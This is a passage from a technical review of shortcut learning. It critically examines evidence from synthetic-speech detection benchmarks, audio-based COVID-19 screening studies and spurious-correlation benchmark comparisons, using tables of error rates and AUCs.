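*Channel effects* (C_i), such as phone lines and compression, also alter the recording but do not depend on the mechanism. The mechanism causes both the label and the pipeline artefacts, so this is one of the few cases where "confounder" applies in its strict sense.

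A detector has a *confounded shortcut dependency* on an artefact if the artefact is associated with the label in the training data and the detector's internal representation depends on the artefact even when the synthesis traces are held fixed. Domain shift, by contrast, usually means a change in the channel, which harms detectors whether or not they learned the right features.

The condition on the representation is not enough to show a shortcut, because a network can encode the length of a silence without using it to decide. Evidence of a shortcut also requires a change in the network's decisions.

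To check the association with the label, Rubio and colleagues compared eleven acoustic properties between human and synthetic speech. In ASVspoof 2019, properties related to non-speech separated the two classes well in both the training and test data. The separation was weaker in the 2021 test data and almost absent in the ASVspoof 5 test data, from which the organisers had trimmed the non-speech parts. The ASVspoof 5 training data still had the imbalance, so adding it to the 2019 data made the association stronger.

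For the other condition, they altered the test recordings and measured the change in detection cost. They added four seconds of silence or noise before or after the speech, removed bands of frequencies, lowered the sampling rate, added noise throughout or changed the volume. All five detectors combined XLS-R, a large network pretrained on unlabelled speech, with a smaller classifier. Three were trained with RawBoost, and two with a broader set of alterations that also trimmed non-speech, simulated phone lines and blanked out short stretches of sound.

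### Large ratios from small costs

The detection cost is a weighted sum of the two kinds of error. Rubio and colleagues report the relative change:

δ = (cost on altered recordings − cost on clean recordings) / cost on clean recordings

Their most striking result is a δ above 60 for one RawBoost detector when silence precedes the speech. The last column below, calculated by multiplying their figures, gives a different impression. All rows are for ASVspoof 2019, with silence added before recordings of both classes.

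| Training | Clean cost | δ | Cost with silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawBoost, 2019 data, XLS-R frozen | 0.109 | +0.82 | 0.20 |
| RawBoost, 2019 data | 0.004 | +63.07 | 0.26 |
| Broad program, 2019 data | 0.203 | −0.11 | 0.18 |
| RawBoost, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data | 0.006 | +14.94 | 0.10 |
| Broad program, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data | 0.261 | +0.98 | 0.52 |

The change raised the cost of the detector with the δ of 63 from only 0.004 to 0.26, about the same as the broadly trained detectors' cost on clean recordings. This rise is a serious failure, and it supports the claim that the detector was sensitive to non-speech, but the other detectors were not necessarily safer to use.

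The ratios also obscure the benefit of more training data. Rubio and colleagues conclude from the fourth detector that a larger dataset does not remove the shortcut if it has the same imbalance. That detector did remain sensitive, but it had the lowest cost of the five when silence was added. The detector trained broadly on both datasets had the highest cost, which contradicts their statement that broad training left detectors "fully decoupled" from non-speech.

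With silence added to only one class, δ was 63.73 for the RawBoost detector with 2019 data and 0.49 for its broadly trained counterpart, a ratio of 130. The absolute increases in cost were 0.25 and 0.10, a ratio of about 2.6. δ also exaggerates the difference between years. With noise before the speech in one class, the RawBoost detector's δ fell from 65.95 on the 2019 data to 0.67 on the 2021 data, but the absolute increase only fell from 0.26 to 0.20. Most of the apparent hundredfold improvement comes from the higher clean cost in 2021, which was 0.302.

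Rubio and colleagues warn about denominators near zero and list the clean costs, so readers can make these corrections. They also acknowledge in their conclusion that broad training considerably worsened overall performance.

### Did the speech survive the padding?

The detectors take an input of 64,600 samples, just over four seconds. Four seconds of padding is 64,000 samples. If the program padded the start of a recording before cutting it to length, only 600 samples of the original would remain, about 0.04 seconds, and any detector would fail, whether or not it had learned a shortcut. Rubio and colleagues do not state whether the padding came before or after the cutting.

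The results suggest that the detectors received more speech than the first 600 samples. A detector that gives every recording the same answer normally has a normalised cost of at least 1, but four of the five detectors had a cost of 0.26 or less with silence before the speech. Both classes had the same padding, so the detectors must have used something in the original recordings. Padding at the end also raised the cost of the most affected detector, to about 0.18, even though it would leave the opening speech in place if the program kept the first four seconds. The first 600 samples might still contain hints about the class. Repeating the test with half a second of padding would remove this doubt.

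If the program instead cut the recordings first and padded them afterwards, the detector would receive all the speech it normally does, but the input would be twice its usual length and half silent. Rubio and colleagues chose padding much longer than the non-speech in the training data, so the test also involves a domain shift, as when a network trained on sine waves is tested on square waves. The training data for the broadly trained detectors included trimmed and partly blanked recordings, which may have made the padding less unfamiliar to them. Swapping silences of ordinary length between human and synthetic recordings would be a cleaner test.

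### Can the synthesis traces stay visible?

Rubio and colleagues argue that later processing can hide the traces a synthesis system left but can't change them. If padding hides nothing, a rise in cost must come from the pipeline artefact. Padding hides nothing in the waveform, since the added silence leaves the speech samples unchanged, but it may hide traces in what the detector receives. XLS-R relates each moment of a recording to all the others, so four seconds of silence can change how it represents the speech. The silence also reduces the share of speech in the input to a classifier that combines evidence over time.

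Rubio and colleagues set the threshold on clean recordings and kept it fixed, so padding that shifts all the scores in one direction raises the cost even if the detector still ranks human speech above synthetic speech. The equal error rate would not rise in that case, because it uses a new threshold for each test. Reporting both measures would show whether padding made the detector worse at separating human from synthetic speech or only shifted the scores.

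Rubio and colleagues' interpretation of the other alterations depends on assumptions about where the traces are. All five detectors performed much worse when frequencies below 2 kHz were removed, and they conclude that this hid genuine traces. They attribute the effect of padding to a shortcut because it affected some detectors much more than others. But that difference could also arise because some detectors handle unfamiliar sound better, and removing a shortcut that all five had learned would look the same as hiding a genuine trace. The corpus analysis is a better reason to suspect that detectors rely on non-speech, because it shows that the cue was available in training.

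### Speaker identity in ASVspoof 5

Like silence, a speaker's voice can be an accidental cue. In *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal*, Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) sorted the ASVspoof 5 training recordings into 32 clusters of similar voices. Only a few clusters contained any human speech, so a detector could learn which voices are usually fake.

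One study trained a detector to discard speaker identity through a gradient reversal layer, as DANN does with domains, and limited how much information the speaker branch received. Over nine other datasets combined, the error rate fell from 13.67% to 10.15%. This is consistent with detectors using speaker identity as a shortcut, but limiting the information without the reversal layer lowered the rate to 11.83%, so not all of the gain comes from hiding the speaker.

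### ShiftySpeech: changing the conditions one group at a time

In *Less is More for Synthetic Speech Detection in the Wild*, Garg, Cai and colleagues (2025) built ShiftySpeech, a benchmark in which silence and speaker identity are much less likely to reveal whether a recording is synthetic. It has more than 3,000 hours of synthetic speech from six text-to-speech systems and twelve *vocoders*, programs that turn a compact description of a sound into a waveform. For the vocoder tests, they passed real recordings through each vocoder. The real and synthetic versions share the speaker and the words, and they should also share the pauses, because a vocoder follows the timing of its input.

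The detectors were trained on recordings of a single English speaker, each with fakes from one vocoder. The table shows error rates on speech from other sources, averaged over the twelve test vocoders, for the best and worst training vocoder.

| Source of the speech | Trained on HiFi-GAN (%) | Trained on WaveGlow (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese speech | 1.22 | 15.98 |
| Podcasts | 8.35 | 36.20 |
| Celebrity speech | 8.40 | 38.27 |
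| Audiobooks | 9.08 | 34.22 |
| Chinese speech | 10.67 | 27.36 |
| YouTube | 17.17 | 42.23 |
| Average | 9.14 | 32.37 |

YouTube recordings, with their varied background noise and microphone distances, were the hardest for every detector. Language had no consistent effect. The Japanese recordings were the easiest, although the detectors' training recordings included no Japanese or Chinese. The collections also differ in speakers, equipment and style, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of language or noise.

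Vocoders are easier to compare because each one processes the same source recordings. Averaged over detectors and sources, the error rate ranged from 7.05% for Parallel WaveGAN to 34.64% for BigVGAN. Changing the vocoder therefore hurt detection at least as much as changing the source.

These are tests of domain shift, so unlike the processing experiments of Shim and colleagues, they don't reveal which cue a detector was using.

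More varied training data did not reliably help. Detectors trained on six vocoders had average error rates of 13.57% to 14.79%, compared with 9.14% for training on HiFi-GAN alone. Training on four speakers instead of one reduced errors, but adding more speakers helped little. Adding noise to the training recordings lowered the error rate on Japanese speech from 1.22% to 0.78% but raised it on Chinese speech from 10.67% to 15.74%. Garg and colleagues suspect that older vocoders leave obvious flaws that a detector learns as shortcuts, which would fit the preference for simple features that Shah and colleagues found in images.

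However, "less is more" holds only for the right vocoder. The seven single-vocoder detectors had an average error rate of about 18%, and five of them did worse than every detector trained on six vocoders. Without the test results, someone choosing a single vocoder would have done better, on average, with a mixture of six. Garg and colleagues chose HiFi-GAN based on its results on ShiftySpeech. They then trained five detectors on it, with four speakers each, and combined them. On In-the-Wild, a separate collection of real and fake speech from the internet, the combination had an error rate of 5.70%, slightly better than the previous best of 6.10%. This result is better evidence for HiFi-GAN than its lead on ShiftySpeech, because they had not used In-the-Wild to choose the vocoder.

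## Observational evidence: COVID-19 screening from voice recordings

Researchers can pass one recording through twelve vocoders so that only the vocoder changes, but to study a disease they usually have to compare different people, who also differ in many other ways. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups trained classifiers to recognise infection from coughs or speech, hoping to create a cheap smartphone test. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) counted 93 papers supporting the idea by July 2022, 44 of which reported scores above 0.90 on scales where 1 is perfect. They then tested the idea on 67,842 people in the UK and concluded that the classifiers mostly detected symptoms that people could have reported themselves.

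### Recordings, classifiers and ROC-AUC

Every participant had a result from a PCR test, the standard laboratory test for the virus. Of these participants, 23,514 tested positive and 44,328 tested negative. Between March 2021 and March 2022, they used their own phones or computers to record a sentence about afternoon tea, three sharp breaths, one forced cough and three more coughs in a row.

Coppock and colleagues compared three classifiers. A support vector machine (SVM) classified recordings with a linear boundary based on 6,373 standard acoustic measurements. A Bayesian neural network also estimated how uncertain each prediction was. The third was a transformer pretrained on more than two million unlabelled clips. The researchers fixed the analysis plan in advance, including the training and test sets, so they could not pick whichever comparison gave the most striking result.

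Each classifier gives a recording a score and labels the person infected if the score is above a chosen threshold. *Sensitivity* is the share of infected people above the threshold, and *specificity* is the share of uninfected people below it. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The ROC curve plots this trade-off, and the area under it, the *ROC-AUC* or AUC, is the probability that a random infected person scores higher than a random uninfected one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. When the predictor is the answer to a yes-or-no question, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

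The AUC depends on which infected and uninfected people are in the test set, but not on what share of them are infected.

### How enrolment tied symptoms to infection

The volunteers came through two channels. NHS Test and Trace was a testing service for people who had symptoms, had been near a case or had a positive rapid test. REACT-1 was a survey that invited random people from health service records. Budd, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19*, explain that the study used Test and Trace to obtain more positive cases, and at first mainly invited people who had tested positive. Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, give the result for recordings made up to November 2021:

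| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| **Test and Trace** | 13,035 | 962 |
| **REACT-1** | 164 | 22,857 |

A rule based only on the channel would classify 97% of these people correctly. Synthia's Melody, which shares authors with this study, links timbre to key this strongly only near its highest level of bias.

A classifier receives no information about the channel, but it can pick up audible differences between the two groups. In the same data, 95% of Test and Trace participants had symptoms, compared with 22% of REACT-1 participants. The median age of infected people was also 12 years lower than that of uninfected people.

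In the causal graph, infection leads to symptoms, and enrolment is a common effect of both, because symptoms prompt people to get tested and a positive result makes an invitation more likely. By the selection formula, symptoms and infection can therefore be more strongly linked among volunteers than in the population. Symptoms also affect the recording, so a classifier can use a cough to predict infection. Coppock and colleagues wanted to find a separate causal path, in which infection changes the sound in a way that people cannot notice themselves.

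They compared the volunteers with an illustrative general population in which 2% are infected:

| | Volunteers | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people with symptoms | 96% | 65% |
| Uninfected people with symptoms | 27% | 20% |
| Correlation of symptoms and infection | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| AUC of asking "Any symptoms?" | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The two correlations exaggerate the effect of selecting people by symptoms, because a correlation also depends on how common infection is. Increasing the share of infected people to 35%, as among the volunteers, without regard to symptoms would by itself raise the correlation to about 0.45. The AUC does not depend on how common infection is, so its rise from 0.73 to 0.85 is a fairer measure of how much enrolment made the task easier.

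### Matching infected and uninfected people

*Matching* removes the link by keeping equal numbers of infected and uninfected people within each group of similar people. Suppose a dataset contains these women in their forties:

| | Infected | Not infected | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With a cough** | 300 | 20 | 20 |
| **Without a cough** | 10 | 500 | 10 |

Before matching, a rule that equates coughing with infection is right for 800 of the 830 women, or 96%. Matching keeps all 20 uninfected women with a cough and a random 20 of the 300 infected ones. Among the women without a cough, it keeps all 10 who are infected and a random 10 of the 500 who are not. The rule is then right for 30 of the remaining 60 women, no better than guessing. But matching has discarded 770 women, and it would remove any group whose members were all infected or all uninfected.

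Coppock and colleagues matched infected and uninfected people on recruitment channel, ten-year age band, gender, asthma, cough, sore throat, shortness of breath, runny or blocked nose, and whether they had any symptoms. This left 907 people in each group from a test set of 11,121.

The table shows the AUC for the recorded sentence, which gave the best results. The "harder" test set included languages, ethnic groups and places absent from the training data, and deliberately over-represented unusual cases such as infected people without symptoms.

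| Test set | SVM | Bayesian network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.796 | 0.834 | 0.846 |
| Harder set | 0.732 | 0.776 | 0.800 |
| Harder set, matched | 0.596 | 0.623 | 0.619 |
| Recordings after November 2021 | 0.766 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Recordings after November 2021, matched | 0.591 | 0.614 | 0.621 |

The main result is that the transformer's score fell from 0.846 (95% confidence interval 0.838–0.854) to 0.619 (0.594–0.644). On the random split, it did about as well as the single question about symptoms. But the classifiers in the first row were trained on different data from those in the other rows. The fall from 0.800 to 0.619 measures the effect of matching better, because the same trained transformer produced both scores.

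The transformer scored 0.818 on people who joined after November 2021, and its score fell only when Coppock and colleagues matched these participants. Testing on new recordings alone would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Other evidence suggests that the transformer relied on symptoms. In a preprint of the same title, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) plotted the recordings so that those with similar internal representations were close together. In the unmatched set, infected people clustered together, but the clusters also corresponded to who had a cough. In the matched set, the recordings still clustered by cough but no longer by infection.

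Symptoms might have kept the transformer from learning a subtler sign of infection, as Lin and colleagues suggest timbre interfered with learning key. To test this, Coppock and colleagues also trained the transformer on 5,198 matched people. Its AUC was 0.635 on the matched test set, barely higher than before, and 0.604 on later matched recordings, slightly lower than before. If symptoms were hiding a strong signal, the transformer could not learn it from that many people. However, Coppock and colleagues did not balance this training set by recruitment channel, so the transformer could still have used audible differences between the channels as a shortcut.

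Accurate test results do not prevent enrolment bias. In the 2021 letter *Bias and privacy in AI's cough-based COVID-19 recognition*, Perez-Espinosa and colleagues responded to a comment by Coppock and others. They pointed out that their participants had attended a test centre, where health staff supervised them and took PCR tests. In a reply under the same title, the critics agreed that this was one of the better datasets. The UK participants also all had PCR results, yet a random split of their data still gave an inflated score.

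### A recording against a questionnaire

Asking people about their symptoms costs almost nothing, so a recording is useful for screening only if it adds information beyond their answers. To measure this, Coppock and colleagues sampled their volunteers to simulate a general population. In this population, 65% of infected people had symptoms, as did 10%, 20% or 30% of uninfected people. Both groups had the same age distribution and equal numbers of men and women.

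The transformer was compared with a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that used questionnaire answers and personal details such as age. A second random forest also received the transformer's score. The "Any symptoms?" column is calculated from the symptom rates.

| Uninfected people with symptoms | "Any symptoms?" | Audio | Questionnaire | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.775 | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.819 |
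| 20% | 0.725 | 0.733 | 0.757 | 0.787 |
| 30% | 0.675 | 0.716 | 0.733 | 0.761 |

The questionnaire did better than audio in all three cases. In the middle case, audio scored about the same as the single question. Adding audio to the questionnaire raised the AUC from 0.757 (0.743–0.771) to 0.787 (0.772–0.801), a small gain but too large to be sampling error. The claim of "no evidence" in the paper's title therefore fits audio alone better than it fits the combination.

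But the gain may overstate what audio would add in practice. The random forest might have scored higher if it had also used the volunteers' answers about fever, fatigue, headache and loss of smell. Coppock and colleagues do not list recruitment channel among the properties they balanced in the simulated population. If most of the infected people in that population came from Test and Trace and most of the uninfected people came from REACT-1, the transformer could benefit from any audible difference between the channels.

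The same pattern appeared in a separate dataset that Han and colleagues collected. In a simulated general population drawn from it, symptoms gave an AUC of 0.79 (0.71–0.87) and coughs gave 0.68 (0.59–0.77). The wide intervals make this weaker evidence than the UK result.

Whether a gain of 0.03 is worth having depends on the costs of each error. Coppock and colleagues measure the benefit of a test in infections prevented. If a false negative does no extra harm, the expected benefit per test is

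benefit = π · (R − ε) · sensitivity − (1 − π) · ε · (1 − specificity)

Here π is the share of people who are infected, R is how many others each would infect without isolating, and ε is the harm of isolating one person, measured in infections. Suppose 2% are infected, R is 1, and the test is the single question about symptoms, with a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.80. If ε is 0.02, the test has a net benefit equivalent to preventing about 9 infections per 1,000 people. If ε is 0.2, it does net harm equivalent to about 29 infections per 1,000 people.

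When Coppock and colleagues chose the best threshold for each model, neither the questionnaire nor the combination was better in every situation they considered. A higher AUC does not guarantee a greater benefit, because the AUC averages over all thresholds and a screening programme uses only one.

### Why remove the effect of symptoms?

Symptoms differ from the cues in the earlier benchmarks because infection causes some of them. A classifier that detects a cough caused by COVID-19 is, in a sense, detecting COVID-19. Matching on symptoms removes part of this real effect. The matched AUC of 0.619 therefore measures how well a classifier can use recordings to separate infected from uninfected people who give the same answers to the matched questions, not how much information about infection a voice contains.

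This is the right question for a screening programme that can ask about symptoms. Coppock and colleagues point out that it is less relevant when a system monitors people passively, or when people have a reason to lie. For those uses, the general-population AUC of about 0.73 is a better guide, though the same doubt about recruitment channels applies.

Matching also changes who is compared. Since only 164 infected people in the earlier data came from REACT-1, at least 743 of the 907 matched pairs must have come from Test and Trace. About 93% of the matched people had symptoms. The uninfected people with symptoms presumably had colds or other conditions, so the task was largely to tell COVID-19 from other illnesses. A classifier could score above 0.5 by recognising those other illnesses, and its score could then change with which illnesses were circulating.

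A recording would be most valuable for infected people without symptoms, because a symptom questionnaire cannot identify them. The matched set has only about 63 of these people, so even with as many uninfected people for comparison, an AUC near 0.62 would have a margin of error of about 0.10. Coppock and colleagues divided both matched test sets into 88 groups of similar people to look for any in which the transformer worked unusually well. In 84 of them, the confidence interval included 0.62, but some groups had as few as ten infected people, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

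### What could explain the remaining 0.62

Matching balances only the variables that the researchers recorded and matched on. In this study, an *unmeasured confounder* is any unrecorded factor that affects the sound and accompanies infection. The remaining 0.62 could come from the infection itself, unreported symptoms, or differences in how people made their recordings.

Recorded variables outside the matching list can contribute too. Pigoli and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the participants' records, without any audio, and compared it with the audio SVM:

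| Test set | Records only | Audio SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Harder set | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Harder set, matched | 0.59 | 0.60 |

If matching had balanced everything in the records, the regression would have scored 0.50 in the last row. Its score of 0.59 suggests that some imbalance remained, perhaps in symptoms such as fever or loss of smell, or in age within each ten-year band. The matching also accounted only for whether someone had a cough, not how bad it was. The audio model's score could come from the same imbalances, but the two models could also have reached similar scores using different information.

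Recording conditions are harder to check because, as Budd and colleagues state, the study did not collect information about devices or surroundings. Participants usually knew their test result when they made the recording, so infected people may have been isolating in a different room or coughed differently.

### Two checks for unmeasured confounders

Coppock and colleagues tried two ways to find out how much of the remaining score came from confounders. Both methods depend on strong assumptions, and the researchers call the results inconclusive.

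One check uses a classifier that is meant to be too weak to detect COVID-19:

1. Find the main ways in which the recordings of uninfected people vary, and describe everyone's recording using only a few of these.
2. Train an SVM on the simplified recordings to predict infection.
3. Remove the people it classifies correctly, since a model this weak has presumably used a confounder.
4. Test the transformer on the people who remain.

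They repeated this with one more type of variation each time, up to 14. With 14 types, the same kind of SVM could tell coughs from laughs, a task they assumed to be easier than detecting COVID-19, with about 80% accuracy. After the removals, the transformer's average accuracy over the two classes fell from 0.59 to 0.51, close to guessing.

This result is weak evidence of confounding, because removing the cases one classifier gets right also lowers the score of any classifier that makes similar predictions. If the SVM and the transformer made the same prediction for everyone, the transformer would be wrong about every remaining person, even if both had learned a real sign of infection. The weak SVM would also be right about many people by luck.

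The other check replaces each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person, but keeps the label "infected". If the SVM relied on a sound that only infected people make, its AUC should drop to 0.50. It fell from 0.60 to 0.55, and Coppock and colleagues attribute the remaining margin above 0.50 to unmeasured confounders.

This assumes that the sign of infection never occurs in uninfected people. But if COVID-19 made voices hoarse, the closest match for a hoarse infected person would probably be a hoarse uninfected person. The replacement would keep the hoarseness, and the SVM could still score above 0.50. An AUC of 0.55 is therefore consistent with a real effect of infection that other illnesses also cause.

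Recording the same people before and after infection would give better evidence, since it would hold each person's usual voice constant. Studies that deliberately infect volunteers could do this. Budd and colleagues recruited some participants from such a study, but left them out of the dataset because there were too few to guarantee anonymity. Each person would still need to use the same device in the same room for both recordings, preferably without knowing their test result.

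## Comparisons across benchmarks: whether results carry over

People training a classifier on new data usually pick a method that did well on published benchmarks. This makes sense only if success on a dataset such as Waterbirds predicts success elsewhere. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that it often does not. They used SubpopBench, a library that scores 22 training methods by worst-group accuracy, and correlated the scores on one dataset with those on another.

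Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Results on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with those on NICO++, which shows objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, rock and water. DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a network, had the highest published score on Waterbirds but the second lowest on NICO++.

Some of this disagreement may be noise. Bell and colleagues' own analysis lists NICO++ scores of 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%. These equal 15, 16 and 17 correct answers out of 45, which would fit a worst group of 15 test images scored over three training runs. If the group is that small, the best method beat GroupDRO, which trains for the group where the network does worst, by only two correct answers. The ranking on Waterbirds isn't stable either. DFR leads the published results, but LISA, which trains on blends of two examples, leads the results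 that Bell and colleagues use in the rest of the paper.

### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose that a benchmark for spurious correlations should have three properties:

- **ERM failure.** Ordinary training produces unequal accuracy across groups.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark agrees with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones.

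They measure the first two with standard deviations, one across groups and one across methods. The third needs a definition of "similar", so they introduce a statistic, K, for how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task. To calculate it, they train the same kind of network twice, once with ERM and once with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size. They then compare the two networks on the worst test group:

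K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted network) / P(correct labels | ERM network) ]

Suppose an ERM network assigns a 20% probability to the correct label for a waterbird on land, and the reweighted network assigns it 60%. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm is about 1.1. A K near zero means reweighting hardly helps the worst group, so the spurious correlation is probably not the main difficulty.

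For a whole group, the formula multiplies the probabilities of all the images, so K would grow with the size of the group. The published values range only from −0.47 to 2.39, which suggests they are averages per image. If so, reweighting makes the correct label about 3.7 times as probable on a typical Waterbirds image (K = 1.32) and less probable on a typical NICO++ image (K = −0.47).

A script generates Waterbirds, so Bell and colleagues could vary the dataset to check K. K rose when they strengthened the link between bird and background, fell when they covered the backgrounds with noise, and rose when they put the noise on the birds instead. Mutual information, a common measure of how strongly cue and label go together, did not change with the noise because it depends only on the annotations, not on the images.

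The table gives their main results. The last column is the slope of a line, which is how much the correlation with other benchmarks falls for each unit of difference in K.

| Benchmark | Task and cue | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour; gender | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays; race and gender | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
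| Waterbirds | Birds; land or water | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | Birds; city or country | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments; groups mentioned | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | Digits; colour | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | Animals or plants; Asia or Europe | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | Cats or dogs; indoors or outdoors | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
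| ImageNetBG | Nine kinds of object; background | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | Sentence pairs; negation words | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG meets none of the requirements. However, the SubpopBench version has no background labels, so its groups are presumably the nine classes. If so, the small spread shows that the classes are about equally hard, but it doesn't show whether networks use the backgrounds.

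Colored MNIST separates methods that work from those that fail, but it is little use for ranking the ones that work. It has one of the largest spreads across methods, 22.45 points, yet three of the better methods, LISA, ReSample (which draws examples from small groups more often) and GroupDRO, score within 0.3 points of one another.

Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a dataset without a usable cue. A simple classifier could tell Asian from European pictures no better than chance. They judge that the dataset still passes the first two requirements, so unequal accuracy across groups is not enough to show that a network uses a shortcut, because some groups are harder than others. They set no numerical pass mark, and a spread of 2.96 across methods passes while 2.16 fails.

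### Does agreement show that a benchmark is valid?

The third requirement matters most because it is the one that Animals vs. Plants fails. It is based on the premise that two benchmarks with a similar K should rank methods similarly. There are several reasons to doubt that similar rankings show validity.

K measures how much reweighting improves on ERM, and the 22 methods include ERM, reweighting and similar methods such as ReSample. If K is high on two datasets, reweighting and similar methods will tend to beat ERM on both, which is enough to make the scores correlate. K therefore predicts some of the agreement between datasets because of how it is defined. Bell and colleagues got nearly the same values when they recalculated K with GroupDRO in place of reweighting, but the same concern applies because GroupDRO also uses group labels to improve performance on the worst group.

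Waterbirds and Citybirds have the highest convergent validity, but they are near copies and would agree just as well if they shared a flaw. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds with the Waterbirds script, changing the backgrounds and keeping the group sizes. Each dataset is therefore compared with one at zero difference in K, where agreement is presumably high, and this steepens both lines.

The verdict on MultiNLI has a more specific problem. K depends on the network, and Bell and colleagues say in a footnote that values from ResNet-50, their image network, are not comparable with values from BERT, their text network. But their slopes for MultiNLI and CivilComments, their only two text datasets, come from comparisons with all the other datasets, including the image ones.

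Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Noise limits how well any two benchmarks can correlate. Repeating all the experiments on one dataset might give scores that correlate at 0.8 with the first set, while repeating them on another dataset gives a correlation of only 0.3. Scores on the two datasets can then be expected to correlate at no more than √(0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.49, even if they measure exactly the same thing. Some benchmarks also ought to disagree because they test different kinds of shift. *OoD-Bench* found that methods suited to new visual styles can do badly when a correlation changes.

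### Choosing a method from the closest benchmark

A more direct test is to choose a method on one dataset and see how it does on another. Bell and colleagues treated each image dataset in turn as new, found the valid benchmark with the closest K, and chose the method that did best on that benchmark. The table compares that method's worst-group accuracy with that of ReSample, which had the best average over the valid benchmarks, and with the best score any method achieved.

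| New dataset | Closest benchmark | Method chosen | Chosen method (%) | ReSample (%) | Best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | CBLoss | 87.41 | 85.37 | 87.78 |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | ReWeight | 73.95 | 74.21 | 75.08 |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | LISA | 88.52 | 88.16 | 90.50 |
| Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | LISA | 71.09 | 70.99 | 71.09 |
| MetaShift | Colored MNIST | LISA | 72.31 | 80.00 | 80.00 |
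| NICO++ | MetaShift | ReSample | 35.56 | 35.56 | 37.78 |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds | ReWeight | 86.68 | 85.57 | 86.98 |

In six of the seven cases, the chosen method came within about two points of the best. The exception is MetaShift, where the method chosen based on Colored MNIST scored nearly eight points below the best.

Bell and colleagues also tried Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, with regions as groups. The chosen method scored 59.25%, compared with 58.81% for ReSample and 58.65% for GroupDRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks. They report that the closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, including a tie on NICO++ and a lead of 0.1 points on Colored MNIST. Averaged over all eight, the closest-benchmark rule scored 71.8%, GroupDRO 71.5% and ReSample 72.3%. ReSample may have had an unfair advantage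 if the average used to select it included the dataset under test. Even so, the case for matching datasets by K is weak, and a sensible default method did about as well.

This is fairly encouraging evidence for the benchmarks when the cue is already known. All the methods had group labels available, and Bell and colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so the results do not show how to choose a method when nobody has identified the cue.

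Results are more consistent across benchmarks on whether a method helps than on how much it helps. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that its method improved on ERM by 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA, but only 6.6% on Colored MNIST.

### Accuracy on the line

Results from ordinary image benchmarks suggest that special methods for robustness may be unnecessary. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on variants of the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on satellite images and on a generated task about the position of objects. Models with higher accuracy on familiar data nearly always had higher accuracy on shifted data too. If this held everywhere, developers could expect to improve robustness by improving ordinary accuracy. The pattern also fits Gulrajani and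 Lopez-Paz's finding that well-tuned ERM matches specialised methods on most datasets.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the pattern comes from the choice of test data. In many benchmarks, they say, the shift does not make the cue harmful, so a model that uses it still does well.

A benchmark can change how often a cue agrees with the label and still rank a model that relies on the cue above one that ignores it. Suppose one model relies partly on the cue and is 99% accurate when the cue agrees with the label and 60% accurate when it conflicts. Another ignores the cue and is 90% accurate in both cases. If the cue agrees 95% of the time in training, the first model scores 97% on data with the same rate of agreement. On a test set where the cue agrees 80% of the time, the first model still leads,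 by 91.2% to 90%. The second model leads only when agreement drops below about 77%.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derived the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on a cue, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. They then audited leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's article on this work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), reports that the audit covered datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of shifts from real applications. The recommendations it lists include preferring benchmarks without accuracy on the line and not averaging results across datasets.

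One objection is that this selects benchmarks by their results. A dataset may show accuracy on the line because the cue does little harm in that setting, in which case the benchmark's result is correct. *Understanding Domain Generalization* gives some support to this view. It found that several specialised methods resisted label noise in synthetic experiments with a spurious correlation, but they were not reliably better than ERM on real datasets. It conjectures that ERM's failures from spurious correlations are less pronounced in practice.

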